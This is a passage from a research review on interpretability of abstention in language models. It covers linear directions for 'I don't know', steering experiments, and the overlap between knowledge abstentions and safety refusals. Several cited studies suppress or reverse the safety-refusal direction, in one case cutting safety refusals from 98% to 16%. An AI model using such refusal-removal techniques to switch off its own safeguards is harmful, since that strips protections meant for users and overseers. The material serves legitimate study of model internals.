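The changes were smaller than in the original Gemma 2 experiments. Going by the published formula, the added vector was about 39% as long as the hidden state when pushing towards unfamiliarity, and 13% was enough to push towards familiarity. But Brzezinka added the vector at every token, including those of the reply, and tested it on the same athletes used to compute the direction. The experiment shows that the direction can control abstention in this model, but not that the model's own recognition of a name normally does so.

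### Recognition across languages

Brzezinka also changed the language of the question but kept the name the same. Probes trained on Polish questions and tested on English ones, or the reverse, kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC for telling well-known entities from invented ones. When the test also used new names, probes on the four Bielik models kept 98 to 100%, but those on the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74 to 93%. Most of this signal evidently comes from the name rather than the wording around it, although the first test didn't change the names.

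*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports a similar result for questions in several languages. Signals of what a model knows were in the middle and upper-middle layers, and their linear structure carried over from one language to another.

Facts may carry over less well between languages. In a controlled setting, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found that models can hallucinate a fact in one language that they know in another, because they form separate representations of the fact for each language. If a model recognises a name in a language where it can't recall the fact, the circuit described in Haiku would suppress "I don't know" and the model would guess. An experiment could test this by asking about the same name in both languages and measuring recognition, recall and abstention.

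## Is there a single direction for "I don't know"?

There is probably no single direction for "I don't know", at least in the small chat models that researchers have examined most closely. Several directions can make a model start writing an abstention, and some are nearly at right angles to one another. A direction that separates real names from invented ones almost perfectly can fail to make the model abstain, or even make it abstain less. Some of the confusion arises because "the 'I don't know' direction" can mean four different things.

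### Four meanings

| The direction... | How researchers find it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| detects missing knowledge | Compare questions the model can and cannot answer | It separates new questions of both kinds, whether or not the model abstains |
| predicts abstention | Compare questions the model declines and answers | It separates new questions by what the model goes on to do |
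| causes abstention | Add or remove it while the model runs | Whole replies change into abstentions, or back |
| produces the opening words | Add it, or build it from the model's output vocabulary | Replies begin like abstentions, whatever follows |

A model can have one of these without the others. For instance, the Qwen3 and Bielik models that Brzezinka tested carried a signal for invented names but never abstained. A model can also start with something like "I'm not aware of" and then commit to a false answer. In one experiment, Kazei used 12 wrong answers from Llama 3.2 3B, and all 12 began with a typical abstention word.

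### Three directions in Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei looked for the direction behind abstentions in Qwen3-1.7B, using the replies to his ConfabQA questions, and found three candidates:

- *A probe direction.* A linear probe on the last-layer hidden state separates upcoming abstentions from upcoming wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944.
- *A sparse autoencoder feature.* Feature 2191 is active on all 147 abstentions, but also on 49% of the wrong answers.
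- *An optimized direction.* This is the result of a direct search for the vector that most raises the probability of typical opening words.

Qwen begins nearly all its abstentions with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei used the model's output weights to turn the probe direction into a score for every token. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including Chinese equivalents, and the eleventh was "there", which begins the second most common kind of abstention.

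The feature and the optimized direction are 50 degrees apart. The probe direction is much farther from both, up to 81 degrees from the feature. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so even 81 degrees indicates more overlap than chance would produce.

To test the candidates, Kazei added each one to the hidden state after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. He did this once per question, then let the model write its reply without further changes. The table shows how often the first word became a typical abstention opening, on 201 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. The size of each added vector is given as a percentage of the hidden state's average length.

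| Direction | 12% push | 30% push | 91% push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22% | 35% | 92% |
| Feature 2191 | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Optimized | 54% | 100% | 100% |

All three directions change nearly every opening if the push is large enough, but the probe direction needs a much larger push than the other two, even though it was the only one fitted to tell abstentions from wrong answers. The same gap between predicting abstention and producing it appeared when Kazei refitted the probe to the hidden states before the network's final rescaling step. The new probe was about as accurate as the original (88.9% against 89.4%), but a 91% push along its direction changed only 41% of the openings.

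### What follows the opening

The results differ when one reads the full reply instead of only its first word. Kazei pushed 30 wrong answers, 30 abstentions and 30 correct answers along the probe direction, where a negative push points away from abstention. Qwen3-1.7B itself then graded the full replies.

| Original reply | Outcome | −30% push | No push | +30% push | +90% push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
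| Wrong answer | Abstention opening | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Graded as abstention | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% |
| Abstention | Graded as abstention | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstention | Graded as wrong | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Graded as correct | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% |

A 90% push made 97% of the wrong answers open like abstentions, but only 30% were graded as abstentions. For example, when asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*, the unsteered model named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Both answers were wrong, as the director is Jacques Audiard. The other two directions gave similar results, with 27% and 30% graded as abstentions.

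Kazei then left the hidden state unchanged and forced the reply to begin with "As", which produced abstentions in 37% of cases. Forcing "No" produced them in 27%. With 30 questions per condition, these rates are too imprecise to prove that the methods are equivalent, but there is no evidence that pushing the hidden state did more than forcing the first word.

The agreement also follows from applying the push at the last layer. In a network of this kind, the last layer's output at a given token is used only to score the next token. Later tokens are computed from that position's states in earlier layers, which the push did not change. The push could therefore influence the rest of the reply only through the first word it selected. The experiment shows that these directions can produce the opening words, but it can't show whether any of them takes part in an earlier decision to abstain. Kazei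 leaves pushes at earlier layers to future work.

### A way of speaking, not a store of facts

Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens and not the knowledge behind it. A push of −30%, away from abstention, turned 16 of the 30 abstentions into wrong answers and only two into correct ones. At +90%, towards abstention, the model still gave the right answer to 57% of the questions it had originally got right, often after a cautious opening. If the direction controlled the model's access to facts, the first push should have recovered known answers and the second should have suppressed them.

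The result for correct answers is better evidence than the result for abstentions, because the model clearly had the facts. All 147 of Qwen's abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, so in most of those cases it probably had no fact to retrieve. The evidence from correct answers is still imperfect, since 30% of them became wrong at the same dose. The new opening may have caused these errors, because a model that has written "As of 2024" has to finish a different sentence from the one it would have started.

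Qwen never abstained on the older questions it got wrong, so the probe direction, which was fitted to its abstentions, can't be a general detector of missing knowledge. But it does detect more than recent dates. Among questions about later events alone, the probe distinguished abstentions from wrong answers 87.0% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best classifier that used only the question.

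Kazei also searched the autoencoder's 32,768 features for one that marks wrong answers the way feature 2191 marks abstentions. The strongest candidate responded to questions about awards, and was active on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B therefore seems to answer by default and abstain as a special case, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The failed search supports this only weakly, because the autoencoder came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the chat model's hidden states.

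### The same test in Gemma 2 2B

The test on Gemma 2 2B is more informative because Kazei pushed at layer 19 of 26. Seven more layers process the changed state, and later tokens can use it directly.

Pushing Gemma's state along this direction by 31% of the state's length turned 30% of the model's wrong answers into abstentions, and a push of 92% turned 40%. Pushes of the same length in two random directions turned between 3% and 20%. The highest rate, 87%, took a push about six times as long as the state, and even larger pushes were less effective. The 30% and 40% rates are more informative because they come from moderate pushes.

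Reversing the direction at these moderate strengths had little effect in Gemma, where at least 26 of 30 abstentions remained. In Qwen, the reverse push had a stronger effect than the forward push. The same experiment on Llama 3.2 3B was inconclusive because the model gave so few wrong answers to later questions and every push had a larger norm than the state.

### Detection without control

If there were a single direction for "I don't know", the direction that best detects missing knowledge would also be the best one for controlling abstention. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between these two directions in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matching questions about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two groups with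 an AUROC of 1.000. Invented names can look invented, which makes the task easier, but one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

They built two detection directions and one intervention direction:

- *Difference in means.* This points from the hidden states for real entities to those for invented ones.
- *Cautious words.* The researchers averaged the output vectors, which the model uses to score next tokens, for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", and subtracted the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1".
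- *Refusal words.* This is the intervention direction. They averaged the vectors for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

The cautious-word and refusal-word directions were about 83 degrees apart (cosine 0.12), and the difference-in-means and refusal-word directions were about 93 degrees apart (cosine −0.06). The two detection directions were also 83 degrees apart, although both separated the questions almost perfectly.

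The researchers found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between the two word-based directions in four models, and they treat this small positive overlap as a consistent property of language models. Much of it may come from their choice of words. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", but one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If the output vectors of different words were unrelated and equally long, each of the two agreements would add 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product and the disagreement would subtract 0.05, leaving 0.05. Dividing by the lengths of the two directions, 0.632 and 0.707, gives a cosine of 0.11, almost exactly what they measured in Gemma. The comparison that uses hidden states avoids most of this problem and shows no meaningful overlap.

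Steering with the directions gave mixed results.

| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.000 | Fewer abstentions, more made-up answers |
| Cautious words | about 1 | Made-up answers fall from about 70% to 40% |
| Refusal words | about 0.7 | Abstentions rise from 12 to 16 of 20 |

Only the difference in means clearly shows detection without control. In the other two rows, the contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On the same 20 questions, the cautious-word direction produced 17 abstentions, and the part of the refusal-word direction orthogonal to it produced 16. Galeone and colleagues accept that 20 questions are too few to rank the two directions.

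They then rotated the cautious-word direction 15 degrees towards the refusal words. Adding the rotated direction raised abstention on new questions about obviously invented things from 40% to 73%. On more plausible inventions, such as a "Treaty of Valmora", abstention rose from 13% to 60%. Only one of 55 questions about real things was wrongly declined. This larger test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so it doesn't show that the rotation itself helped.

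They attribute the failure of detection to other information swamping it on the way to the output. On the Norlandia question, the model's state at the layer they examined already favoured "Nor", the start of the invented name, with about 99% probability. Removing the detection component barely changed that prediction.

Other experiments have found directions that both detect unknown entities and control abstention. In the same Gemma model, strong steering with the unknown-entity feature of Ferrando and colleagues caused abstention. Itai and colleagues also used a difference in means between real and invented names. Adding it in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B raised abstention, and subtracting it lowered abstention. Random vectors had no such effect.

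Two differences in method might explain why theirs worked. First, their question pairs differ only in the name, and directions built from separately collected questions had consistently smaller effects. Galeone and colleagues suspect that their own difference in means picked up the structure of the prompts. Second, the layer may matter. Galeone and colleagues steered with the cautious words in layers 20 to 25, where little processing remains that could turn a signal that the name is unfamiliar into a refusal to answer.

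The main results of Itai and colleagues are also harder to attribute to the opening words of the output. Their Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the first word of its output wasn't the first word of its answer. The effects across layers were nearly the same when they turned the reasoning off, with an average correlation of 0.94 for the abstention rate.

### Sounding unsure and being unsure

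Abstention is the extreme end of a range of expressed uncertainty that also includes "maybe" and "I think". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that represents the whole range. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured two quantities for each question.

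*Verbal uncertainty* is how doubtful the answers sound. The prompt included an instruction to hedge if unsure, and a larger Llama model scored the wording of several sampled answers from 0 to 1. A plain "Bournemouth" gets a low score, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" gets a higher one, and a full abstention gets the highest.

*Semantic uncertainty* is how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning. The researchers drew ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups:

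H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of probability in group i. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten mean different things.

The verbal-uncertainty direction is the difference in mean activations between the questions with the most doubtful answers and those with the least doubtful. Directions computed from three question sets were very similar from the middle layers on. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful in all three models, and subtracting it made them more assertive. So one direction is enough to change how unsure a model sounds, though other directions might do the same.

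How unsure a model sounded often had little to do with how unsure it was. The table gives the correlation between the two measures before any steering, and the share of PopQA questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Abstention on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15% |
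| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14% |

The near-zero correlations on PopQA exaggerate the gap between verbal and semantic uncertainty. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, all ten samples declined to answer. Those replies mean the same thing, so semantic uncertainty is 0 while verbal uncertainty is at its maximum. The semantic measure therefore treats consistent abstention as certainty. Consistent with this, the two models that abstained most on PopQA have the lowest correlations. But Mistral abstained about as often as the 70B Llama and has a far lower correlation, so the artifact can't fully explain the low correlations. The more troubling mismatch is the large group of false answers that varied in meaning between samples but sounded confident every time.

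Ji and colleagues used the direction to narrow this gap. When they predicted a hallucination, they steered the model towards doubt with a strength equal to its semantic uncertainty minus its verbal uncertainty, up to a maximum. This cut confident wrong answers by about 30% on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fell from 32.4% of replies to 22.3%. Abstentions rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The remaining 3.4% of replies were wrong but hedged, so most of the improvement came from abstaining rather than hedging.

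A random vector of the same strength also helped. On TriviaQA it achieved about three quarters of the real direction's reduction (from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction), and on the other two datasets it achieved 35% to 40%. Disturbing the model at the right moment evidently accounts for part of the reduction, but the direction adds a good deal on the harder questions.

### Why different directions can have the same effect

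Directions that are far apart can share a component. Suppose a model abstains when its state moves at least 2 units along some direction c. Each unit of movement in a direction 76 degrees from c moves the state about 0.25 units along c, so a push of about 8 units in that direction also makes the model abstain. The part of the push perpendicular to c may have no effect.

This is almost certainly part of what happened with Qwen. After the last layer, only a rescaling and a set of fixed word scores remain. A push there can make "As" overtake another word only if it raises the score of "As" relative to that word, so the three directions must have something in common. Kazei's version of the probe direction has a component of 0.25 along feature 2191, so on this simple account it should need four times the dose. It needed only about twice as much because it also raises the scores of other openings,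 such as "There".

Unrelated directions earlier in the network can also have the same effect if a later component responds to both. For example, an attention head or feed-forward block might trigger an abstention in response to either an unfamiliar name or a date after the training data. The directions for names and dates could be at right angles, but a push along either would still lead to "I don't know". Both explanations can also be true at once. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports, for instance, that directions for different kinds of refusal all increase refusal while changing the reason the model gives.

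One experiment would separate the two explanations. Researchers would push in the middle layers, where both are possible, after subtracting the suspected common component c from each direction d:

d′ = d − (d·c)c

The researchers would then rescale each d′ to its original length and steer with it again, using random directions as controls. If the abstentions disappear, the shared component was causing them. If the directions still cause abstention without it, their effects must converge at a later step. To find that step, the researchers could repeat the steering while holding a candidate component at the value it had without steering. If they have chosen the right component, none of the directions should cause abstention while it is held fixed.

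Che and Li use a related test called *downstream rescue*. They make an early change that alters both a direction's value and the behaviour, then restore only the direction's value at a later layer and measure how much of the behaviour returns. For example, if a model abstains on 60% of unfamiliar names, an early edit lowers this to 20% and the restoration brings it back to 50%, the rescue is 30 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 75%. For the difference-in-means direction between known and unknown entities, rescue was weak in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that much of the influence on abstention bypasses that direction. A weak rescue isn't conclusive, though, because restoring one component may have no effect if the model needs several together.

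The researchers would need a different control to tell whether the direction causes abstention or only produces the opening words of an abstaining reply. They would push the model's activations along the direction in the middle layers, but force the reply to start with the words of the original answer, such as "*Emilia Pérez* was directed by". If the direction only selects an opening, the model should go on to give that answer. If it does more, the model should break off and say that it doesn't know.

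## Do "I don't know" and safety refusals share a mechanism?

Knowledge-based abstentions and safety refusals probably share part of the process by which a chat model declines, but different signals seem to trigger them. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, one team found a cosine of 0.71 between the abstention and refusal directions, while another researcher found 0.12. Differences in the prompts they used probably explain most of that gap.

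In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction mediates the refusal of harmful requests in each chat model they tested. "I don't know" might depend on the same direction, on an unrelated one, or on a separate trigger that leads to a shared mechanism for declining.

### Matched sets of four questions

Harmful requests differ from trivia questions in topic, length and tone, so directions computed from the two will reflect these differences as well as the reason for declining. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by writing questions in sets of four. In their worked example, the four questions are about how to find a phone number and differ only in whose number it is.

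| Reason to decline | Question to decline | Matched control to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named person in the user's building | The building's management office |

GPT-4o mini wrote 600 candidate pairs of questions that models should decline, covering 20 topics. Successive checks left 269 complete sets, each made up of one pair and two control questions that models should answer. The researchers kept the 213 sets on which all six of their models declined both questions in the pair and answered both controls. Three of the models were the ordinary chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The other three were copies that the researchers had trained further, first to abstain when they lacked knowledge and then to refuse unsafe requests.

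They computed two directions at each layer from the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt:

d_K = average of [h(unknown target) − h(its control)]

d_S = average of [h(unsafe target) − h(its control)]

The cosine between d_K and d_S peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network and stayed fairly high after that. The table gives the peak cosine and the accuracy of linear probes at the same layer. The researchers trained each probe to separate one kind of declined question from its controls, then tested it on both kinds.

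| Model | Cosine | Knowledge probe, own kind | Safety probe, own kind | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Llama, further trained | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, further trained | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
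| Gemma, further trained | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, had peak cosines of 0.78 and 0.72. On another 125 matched examples, derived from a public safety benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B had a peak cosine of 0.76.

These cosines are high, but matching the wording does not remove every irrelevant difference. In the phone-number example, both controls replace an individual with an institution, in line with the instructions for writing controls, which recommended public institutions for both kinds of question. If many sets follow this pattern, both directions contain a shift from individuals to institutions, which would raise the cosine even if the two kinds of declining had nothing else in common.

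Son and colleagues tried to rule out the related explanation that shared sentence templates produce the similarity. They found that the hidden states of the two declined questions were less similar than those of the two controls (0.898 against 0.938 in Llama 3 8B). They treat this as evidence against the explanation, but the controls share the templates too, so templates alone could produce that pattern. Subtracting each control is a better safeguard because it removes whatever a question has in common with its own control, though it can't remove a change that occurs in both subtractions.

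### The arithmetic of a shared component

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on a common direction, which sounds like a larger overlap than a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79. In fact the two sets of numbers contain the same information. The common direction is the bisector of the two original directions. If the angle between them is θ, each lies θ/2 from the bisector, and its projection is

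cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ) / 2)

Two directions with a cosine of 0.70 each have a projection of √0.85, or 0.92, on the line halfway between them. A cosine of 0.79 gives a projection of 0.95. Even two directions at right angles, with a cosine of 0, each have a projection of √0.5, or 0.71, so a projection of 0.92 indicates much less similarity than it seems to.

Squaring the cosine gives a more useful figure, the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other.

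| Cosine between the directions | Projection on the bisector | Shared squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 49% |
| 0.19 | 0.77 | 3.6% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0% |

By this measure, the two directions share between half and two thirds of their squared length at the peak layer. That is still a large overlap, although choosing the layer with the highest cosine inflates it somewhat.

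In a test that doesn't depend on the cosine, a probe trained to separate all declined questions from all controls had an AUROC about 0.45 higher than the same probe trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of declined question apart beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. So it is much easier to detect from the hidden state that a question is one to decline than to detect the reason for declining it.

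### Why the probes transfer unevenly

The safety probes work about as well on questions about missing knowledge as on safety questions, with accuracies of 0.81 to 0.86. The knowledge probes' accuracy falls to about 0.6 on safety questions, where guessing would give 0.5. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction consists mostly of the shared component, while the knowledge direction contains more that is specific to missing knowledge.

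Part of this unevenness would appear even if the overlap were symmetrical, because the knowledge questions are easier to separate from their controls. Suppose each group of hidden states forms a round cloud of the same size. For Llama 3 8B, the knowledge probe's accuracy of 94.7% then corresponds to a distance of about 3.2 standard deviations between the group averages, and the safety probe's 81.8% to about 1.8. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.79 with the right one, the distance along it is only 79% as large, which leaves 2.6 and 1.4 standard deviations. The expected transfer accuracies are 90% from safety to knowledge and 76% from knowledge to safety.

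The observed accuracies were 85% and 59%, so this simple model produces about half of the 26-point gap. Real clouds are not round, which may account for some of the rest. The knowledge probe may also rely on cues, such as invented names, that are missing from the safety questions, or its cut-off may be in the wrong place for those questions. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it would help separate these explanations, but the transfer figures are accuracies.

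The prompts also affect which kind of question is easier to separate. Itai and colleagues measured the ratio of the distance between group averages to the spread within each group in Qwen3-4B. It peaked at 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for questions about invented entities, so the safety questions were easier to separate in this case. A transfer test on their prompts might be less uneven, or uneven in the opposite direction.

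### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues summarise their account as "commit-then-specify". On this view, a shared component first commits the model to declining, and later layers then add the reason, which is missing information for "I don't know" and rules or harm for a safety refusal.

Their main evidence for the late stage uses a reference direction from the last layer. They took the part of d_K perpendicular to the bisector and measured how far both directions extended along it at every layer. The values stayed near zero through most of the network and separated sharply in the final layers, with knowledge positive and safety negative. Some of this separation is guaranteed, because two unit vectors always have opposite components perpendicular to their bisector. They also repeated the measurement with reference directions from earlier layers, and most of the separation still came late.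 That result is more informative, but they did not rescale the directions to a common length, and hidden states generally get longer towards the end of a network.

The words these directions affect in the further-trained Llama fit the same account. In the last layer, the common direction raises the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions separates "based" and "presently", on the knowledge side, from "legal", "illegal" and "privacy", on the safety side.

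When Son and colleagues added either direction to the control questions, the further-trained models declined more of them. The increase was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In a pair of examples, adding only the part specific to knowledge produced a reply about missing information, and adding only the part specific to safety produced one about harm or policy. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "unfortunately". Kazei's experiments showed that a reply can open that way and still give an answer, so the rates may overstate how often the models declined.

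The order of the two stages is the weakest part of the account. A model has to detect something about a request before it has a reason to decline. Transfer between the probes is uneven from the early layers, which suggests that the two kinds of question already differ there. In the further-trained Llama and Qwen, the attention heads that contribute most to the common direction are in the last fifth of the network, which is late for an initial commitment. In Gemma, they are spread over earlier layers. The results fit equally well with a model that detects the reason early, commits to declining, and then uses the last layers to word the explanation.

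### Pairs that differ in one phrase

Itai and colleagues built separate directions for unclear questions, missing knowledge and harm, each from 64 pairs that differ in one phrase. To test for a shared mechanism, they steered questions of each kind with the directions for the other two, using 128 new pairs per kind.

In Qwen3-4B, steering with the missing-knowledge direction changed abstention on harmful requests and unclear questions, and steering with the harm direction changed it on unclear questions and questions about invented entities. The direction for unclear questions affected abstention on questions about invented entities but did not change abstention on harmful requests. Steering effects also grew with steering strength in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the only other model tested.

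In one test, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall such a character, and it gave no firm answer. When they weakened the safety direction, the reasoning described Trenton as one of the main characters, and the model named a nonexistent actress, Emily Lacey. The question is harmless, so the safety direction must influence more than how the model handles harmful requests.

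Weakening the direction for unclear questions had a similar effect on a question about who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country. The unsteered model replied that Pineworth was not a real nation, while the steered model credited the anthem to novelist Stephen R. Donaldson. These are selected examples, but the changes in abstention across the test pairs are consistent with them.

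The three directions are only weakly similar. At the layers where each steered best, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and unclear questions, and 0.09 between unclear questions and harm.

Chance is a poor explanation for a cosine of 0.19. Cosines between random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2560, or about 0.02, so 0.19 is nearly ten standard deviations above the average. But the overlap is small, because the square of 0.19 is 0.036, so each direction accounts for less than 4% of the other's squared length. Random directions are also an easy baseline to exceed. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and two differences between averages can overlap because both contain some of this common variation.

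As with the directions in Qwen3-1.7B, even a small overlap can matter when the push is strong. The main experiments used pushes 16 units long, and a push of that length along the knowledge direction also moves the state about 3 units (16 × 0.19) along the safety direction. The researchers tried pushes as short as 2 units and report noticeable effects even from small ones, so 3 units might be enough to change some replies.

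The overlap can't explain everything, though, because cosine similarity is symmetric and the steering effects were not. The harm direction affected unclear questions, but the direction for unclear questions had no effect on harmful requests. One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B refused all the harmful test requests without steering, so those refusals may lie far from the point where a small push would change them.

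### Suppressing one kind of refusal

If both kinds of declining need the same direction, suppressing that direction should end both. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the setting with the strongest effect, suppressing the safety direction reduced safety refusals from 98% to 16%. Knowledge-based abstention rose from 82% to 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model therefore doesn't need the safety direction to say "I don't know."

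The two directions are also nearly orthogonal. Their cosine averaged 0.049 across the layers and never rose above 0.183. At the layer where the safety direction was strongest, the cosine was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma 2 9B.

Suppressing the knowledge direction, however, had only a weak effect, even though a probe at the selected layer separated its two groups of questions perfectly. Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and control in Gemma 2 2B. The direction that Aaliyan compared with the safety direction may therefore detect missing knowledge without making the model abstain. If so, a low cosine similarity shows that the trigger for "I don't know" differs from the safety direction, but not whether the later step of declining is shared.

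This result seems to conflict with the invented actress example, where weakening the safety direction did remove an abstention. But Aaliyan removed the direction, while Itai and colleagues pushed the state the opposite way along it, which can override even a behaviour that doesn't need the direction. The two studies also used different models, so they may have found a real difference between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

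### Why one study finds 0.7 and another 0.19

| Study | How the direction for missing knowledge was built | Where the cosine was taken | Cosine with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Sensitive topics with an invented or unverifiable target | Layer with the highest cosine | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Itai and colleagues | Trivia questions with an invented name | Layer 19 for knowledge, layer 17 for safety | 0.19 |
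| Aaliyan | Contrasting pairs of prompts | Every layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |

Differences between models can't explain much of this. The same chat version of Gemma 2 9B gave 0.71 in one study and 0.12 in another. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are also closely related.

The prompts are the most likely cause. Son and colleagues wrote both kinds of question on the same topics, including stalking, fraud, malware and self-harm. A question about how to find a fictional character's phone number still looks like a request for private information, and a model may decline it partly for that reason. The selection rule required the models to decline, whatever reason they gave. Itai and colleagues instead paired harmful instructions with trivia questions about invented names, which have almost nothing in common with them except that both call for abstention.

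Filtering by behaviour raises the cosine further. Son and colleagues kept only questions that every model declined, so both of their directions compare states that lead to a refusal with states that lead to an answer. Itai and colleagues checked that each pair was well formed but did not require the model to abstain, so their knowledge direction averages over some questions that the model would have answered.

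A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared "about to decline" part with a squared length of 3 and a separate part, at right angles to everything else, with a squared length of 1. The cosine is then 3/4, or 0.75. If the model still refuses every harmful request but abstains on only 30% of the questions about invented names, the shared part of the knowledge direction shrinks to 30% of its former length, and the cosine drops to 0.40 even though the mechanism is the same.

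The choice of layer contributes less. Son and colleagues selected the layer with the highest cosine, while Itai and colleagues compared directions from two different layers. But Aaliyan looked at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found no cosine above 0.183, so picking the best layer isn't enough to produce a cosine of 0.7.

How researchers treat variation between prompts can also change the result, even with the same models and questions. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) compares the safety direction with a direction for impossible problems in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. One such problem is finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. These problems are not harmful requests, and failing to solve them doesn't reflect a gap in the model's knowledge.

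On the full hidden states, the average cosine was 0.24, and it reached 0.78 in one combination of model and task. After they removed the 100 directions along which the answerable problems varied most, the average fell to 0.10 and the maximum to 0.15. They attribute about 81% of the size of the original cosine to the removed directions, which they say reflect topic, format and sentence structure. Some of the 0.7 that Son and colleagues found could have a similar source. But the removal might also take out part of a genuine shared mechanism, if answerable problems differ in how close the model comes to declining them.

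### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared more reasons for declining. Six of its eleven categories are kinds of unsafe or inappropriate request, and one is harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The other four are requests that exceed the model's abilities, treat it as a person, leave out necessary information or have no determinate answer. These four are the closest to "I don't know", but none isolates missing knowledge.

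In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled directions for missing information or ability. Two directions computed for the same category from different prompts had cosines of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

The similarities need more caution because, for ten of the eleven categories, the researchers subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless pool were all the same distance apart, the two directions from the harmless pool would be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. That is the middle of the reported range, and it requires no common mechanism for refusing. Son and colleagues and Itai and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate controls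 for each direction.

Steering gives better evidence that something is shared. Joad and colleagues added each direction to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. Nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything, including the harmless half, an effect the researchers compare to a single control knob. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which in Qwen produced refusal rates of 50% on prompts that called for refusal and 47% on harmless ones. Rates close to 100% can hide differences between directions, but the directions also showed similar trade-offs between wanted and unwanted refusals at lower strengths.

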